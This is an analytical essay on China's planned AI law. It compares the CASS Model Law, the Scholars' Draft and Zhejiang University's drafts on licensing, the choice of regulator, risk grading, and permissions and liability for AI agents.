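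Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reports that the State Council released its own plan on the same day, 11 May. The plan, as quoted in Legal Daily, promises to speed up "comprehensive" legislation. This is more ambitious than the Standing Committee's wording, which refers only to "legislative projects" and could mean one law or several.

Officials have also promised progress on an AI law, without giving a date. In its March work report, the Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation, according to the Global Times (环球时报, 2026). In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up the AI Law, ITHome reported in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the commission, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, along with separate legislation on data,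 computing power, algorithms and the main uses of AI, according to Caixin. The government does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. A draft could still come quickly, because the Standing Committee's plan allows unlisted bills on matters such as national security and new technology.

Agencies have kept making AI rules, and courts have kept deciding AI cases, without the statute. Legal 500 describes separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, labelling, ethics review and AI companions. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI innovation and prevent its risks, but imposes no detailed duties on companies. Courts have disagreed about copyright in AI images. One in Beijing recognised it where the user had exercised enough creative control, while courts in Suzhou and Shanghai found too little human contribution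 in the cases before them. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes. Such an opinion can help judges decide who pays for a loss, but it cannot set up a regulator or a licensing system.

### The scholars' drafts

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published its Model Law in August 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is DigiChina's English translation. The group had produced version 2.0 by the following spring. The rival Scholars' Draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), came out in March 2024. Seven experts from different institutions wrote it, with Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law named first. Neither draft has legal force.

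| Question | Model Law | Scholars' Draft | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One law or several? | One statute | One statute, with a chapter on special uses | Separate rules by technology, on top of general data laws |
| Licence or filing? | Permits for products on a list, filing for others | Filing for "critical AI", permits only where other laws require them | Filing and security assessment for services that can influence public opinion |
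| Who regulates? | A National AI Office | Existing departments under a coordinating mechanism | Several agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration |
| How is risk sorted? | On or off the list | In grades, with extra duties for critical AI | By technology and use |

Zhejiang University released a third draft around 1 October 2026. Red Star News reports in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) that the team visited more than 20 companies and cut the text from 174 articles to 99. The draft's main novelty is how it sorts risk.

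### One statute or many

Zhi Zhenfeng thinks China should keep making rules field by field and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi argues that short, targeted rules have worked against problems such as the misuse of face recognition. Industries differ so much that a law covering all of them might contain little beyond general principles. Court cases and local experiments will also give national lawmakers more experience. Zhi works at the academy that led the Model Law, so scholars there disagree about timing.

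Companies' complaints are the best argument against waiting. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a government research institute who co-wrote the Scholars' Draft, reports that firms cannot tell where the assessment of a large model ends and an ethics review begins. Cheng wants the statute to set up a single system for both. Separate rules tend to make the problem worse, because each can bring its own procedure. Since Cheng wrote, China has added nationwide rules on ethics review, which took effect in March 2026.

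Cheng's proposed law would still state only principles, leaving matters such as road tests for self-driving cars and liability for medical AI to statutes for those industries. Zheng, another drafter, would also leave gaps where scholars have not agreed, for example on property rights in data. The Scholars' Draft does have a chapter on nine special uses, including courts, journalism and self-driving cars, but Zheng presents it as guidance for later laws. These drafters therefore disagree with Zhi mostly about whether the general law or the industry statutes should come first.

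Zhang Linghan mainly wants the law to promote development. Zhang describes China as a leading country that is still catching up, and quotes a line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Zhang's proposed law would have a chapter on supplying computing power, algorithms and data. It would exempt scientific research and free open-source AI, and reduce the liability of firms that had complied with their duties.

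Some of this does need legislation. Article 24 of the Scholars' Draft would let developers train models on copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use serves a different purpose, does not unreasonably harm the owner and names the source. The lawyer Zeng Lin explains in the Procuratorial Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) that a court may use the Interim Measures to judge how careful a company should have been, but not as a direct basis for deciding who has infringed copyright. An amendment to the Copyright Law could also fill this gap, so the argument supports legislation more than a single AI statute.

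Zhi's condition for a unified law is also hard to meet. Lawmakers would need to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules work, and the technology may change before they understand all this. The Zhejiang team issued a second version of its draft, with new rules on AI agents, about five weeks after the first. A national legislature could not revise a law that quickly. This does little to justify postponing the statute, though it is a good reason to leave technical detail out of it.

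The Procuratorial Daily reports an initial consensus among scholars that China should not expect to pass an all-encompassing law in one step, but should set rules before problems occur. Dai Xin, the critic of proportionality who prefers cost-benefit analysis, told Legal Daily that the law should concentrate on a framework that identifies the values everyone in the industry must consider and settles who decides each matter and by what procedure. Such a framework law seems the most practical choice, though it would leave officials to decide how heavy most duties are.

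### Permits and filings

Under the Model Law, the state would keep a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a permit. A company would need the permit before it began research on a listed product. To get one, it would have to be a legal entity in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and submit a security assessment. After a preliminary check of up to 10 working days, the regulator would have 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of 10. The company would have to reapply if a technical improvement changed the risk. Working without a permit could cost it up to 4% of the previous year's revenue.

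Most companies would presumably be off the list. The small company with the news chatbot could then test and launch its product, and file within 10 working days of the launch. According to Zhou Hui of the academy, Version 2.0 requires filing only from unlisted services above a certain number of users, and exempts all unlisted research. That would spare small firms some paperwork, but a threshold based on user numbers has the same weakness as one based on company size.

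Under the Scholars' Draft, the same company would have to assess its chatbot before launch for bias, risks to the public and the adequacy of its safeguards. It could do the assessment itself or use a third party, and would have to keep the report for at least three years. The article on assessment does not require official approval. The company would have to file only if the authorities classified its chatbot as critical AI, or if another rule required it. Critical AI would also need a yearly assessment and a specialised security team.

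For an ordinary chatbot, both drafts impose milder requirements than a licence. They differ most over products that the state considers dangerous. A permit for research is the hardest requirement to justify, because a model in a laboratory has no customers it could harm. But the Model Law's criteria for listing products that need a permit include the damage a product could do if someone acquired it illegally, and a permit might be necessary for a few research models that would be dangerous if stolen. The draft leaves the list to the regulator, which would have to publish it at least six months before the law took effect, and nobody could judge whether the permit system was proportionate before seeing the list.

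Han Xuzhi, who also co-wrote the Scholars' Draft, would keep pure research outside the law because university laboratories would otherwise carry duties meant for products. In a 2022 article, Liu objected that licensing slows digital firms and invites bribery. That objection would also favour filing, though Liu was not writing about AI permits. Liu's other objection, that agencies create licences without authority, would not apply to a permit created by a national statute.

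### Who would regulate

AI regulation is now divided among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the market regulator, the police, and the health and finance regulators. The Cyberspace Administration handles algorithm filings and, according to Legal 500, began a nationwide campaign in April 2026 against AI services that had failed to file or had other faults.

Zhou compares divided regulation to the Chinese saying about nine dragons managing the water, and defends a single authority as a way to avoid it. Under the Model Law, a National AI Office would write rules, maintain the negative list, grant permits and punish violations. The Scholars' Draft would leave each department in charge of its own field, with a national mechanism to coordinate them. Cheng cites a British government paper's finding that general-purpose models cover too many fields for any one regulator's remit,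 and wants the law to leave room for later reform.

A single office could stop two agencies from demanding the same paperwork, but it would not remove the overlap entirely. Health regulators would still have to judge whether a diagnostic tool was safe for patients, and the Model Law calls for other departments to cooperate within their own responsibilities. Article 64 of the Scholars' Draft addresses duplicate assessments more directly. It says the state promotes mutual recognition of their results, but it does not oblige departments to accept each other's assessments. Such an obligation would be a cheaper solution than a new agency.

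The office would also hold a great deal of power, since it would both decide which products need permits and issue them. The Model Law makes decisions in national security reviews of products final. Liu wants courts to ask whether regulators' decisions are reasonable as well as lawful, and a final decision leaves little room for such review. Liu's work on platforms and new industries does not show whether Liu would prefer one regulator or several.

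### Lists, grades and fit

The European Union's AI Act is the usual comparison for tiered regulation. Cheng describes it as imposing lighter duties on lower-risk AI. Most duties apply only to high-risk AI, and the rules for general-purpose models focus on those that pose systemic risks. Cheng concludes that China should likewise regulate a limited area closely and relax the rules elsewhere.

The Scholars' Draft follows much the same pattern. Its critical AI includes systems used in critical infrastructure, systems with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above an unspecified level of computing power, parameters and use. Officials would grade AI and adjust the grades as technology changed.

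Zhou prefers the negative list because unclear grades would raise businesses' costs and make it hard for them to plan. A list is easier to follow once the regulator has written it. But it treats everything off the list alike, and it may neglect low risks, as Song Hualin warned tiered regulation could. Under version 2.0 of the Model Law, an unlisted service with few users would not have to file, so the authorities might learn about it only after something went wrong.

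Both drafts also consider AI's importance to the economy and society, as well as the harm it could do. Under a proportionality test, a system's importance is relevant when it increases the possible harm, for example if the system's failure would cut off a city's electricity. But a system's value to industry alone is no reason to burden its maker.

Zhejiang's draft tries to avoid fixed categories. Sun Xiaoxia, who presented its theory, told Red Star News that risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is and what task people give it. The draft sorts each separately:

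- The ability to act has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously.
- Cognitive maturity also has four levels, which depend on accuracy, the ability to notice abnormal inputs, human control and other factors.
- The task has three levels of impact. The draft presumes a high impact for matters such as health, personal liberty, education, jobs and law enforcement.

These levels allow 48 combinations. Sun's example is AI that reads medical images. It may be excellent at reading many scans quickly but poor at reasoning about a rare disease, so a hospital could use it for the scans but not for difficult diagnoses. If a system performs badly, Sun would give it simpler work instead of scrapping it. Some applications would remain banned whatever their level.

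This approach suits the necessity step well, because moving a system to an easier task is milder than banning it and may protect patients equally well. But it would take a lot of work to apply. The draft requires an assessment for a particular version, use and setting, and a new judgement when the system or task changes, so a company that updates its model every few months might spend much of its time on assessments. Sun acknowledges that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch and how the results should affect liability. Until it does, the levels may look more precise than they are.

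### Agents and access to platforms

The second Zhejiang draft, issued on 7 November 2026, concerns AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. Yang Feng describes its rules in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (2026). An agent could have only the permissions its task requires. If a user asked it to compare prices at two restaurants, it could not order a meal. For actions that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as transferring money or deleting important data, the provider would need safeguards proportionate to the risk. A person might confirm each action, or the user might set limits on amounts and recipients beforehand.

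The user's permission would not entitle the agent to enter another company's platform. But if a food-ordering platform, for example, already let its own agent place orders through a technical interface, it could not refuse another agent merely because that agent came from a competitor. The platform could set reasonable conditions for security, capacity or cost, and would have to explain a refusal and offer a way to challenge it. The draft leaves open what happens when a platform has no such interface and the agent reads the screen and imitates a user's clicks.

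These duties resemble those Liu would place on platforms, particularly the duty to give reasons. They also address a competition problem that Liu's rules on penalties do not, because a platform can shut out a rival's agent without penalizing any of its own users.

When an agent causes a loss, the draft would divide liability according to fault, control and contribution to the damage. If someone paid twice for a meal, an investigator would have to find out whether the agent had sent two instructions or the payment system had carried out one instruction twice. The user could complain to the company that provided the service without first identifying who was responsible, and could normally expect an answer to a request for records within 15 working days. By contrast, version 1.0 of the Model Law would make developers and providers who breached their duties liable unless they could prove they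 were not at fault. This is simpler for victims, who rarely have access to the technical evidence.

### Liu and the drafters

Both the Model Law and the Scholars' Draft adopt inclusive and prudent regulation and contain several measures that Liu recommended in 2022. The Model Law provides for a regulatory sandbox and a list of minor violations that would bring no penalty. It also lets a company escape punishment for some violations if its compliance system proves effective. The Scholars' Draft has a pilot scheme that can reduce participants' liability.

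This resemblance does not show that Liu influenced the drafters. Before Liu's article appeared, Chinese authorities had already adopted the policy and were using sandboxes and lists of minor violations. The 2024 forum, in which people behind both drafts explain their choices, cites nothing by Liu.

The drafts also use proportionality more narrowly than Liu does. The Model Law applies it to the size of fines. The Scholars' Draft applies it to government bodies that use AI in administrative decisions, and its Article 41 directs companies to match their security measures to the size and probability of the risk and the cost of preventing it. Article 41 comes close to Liu's comparison of benefit and harm, but it governs how a company handles a risk and does not require a regulator to justify putting the company's product in a stricter class.
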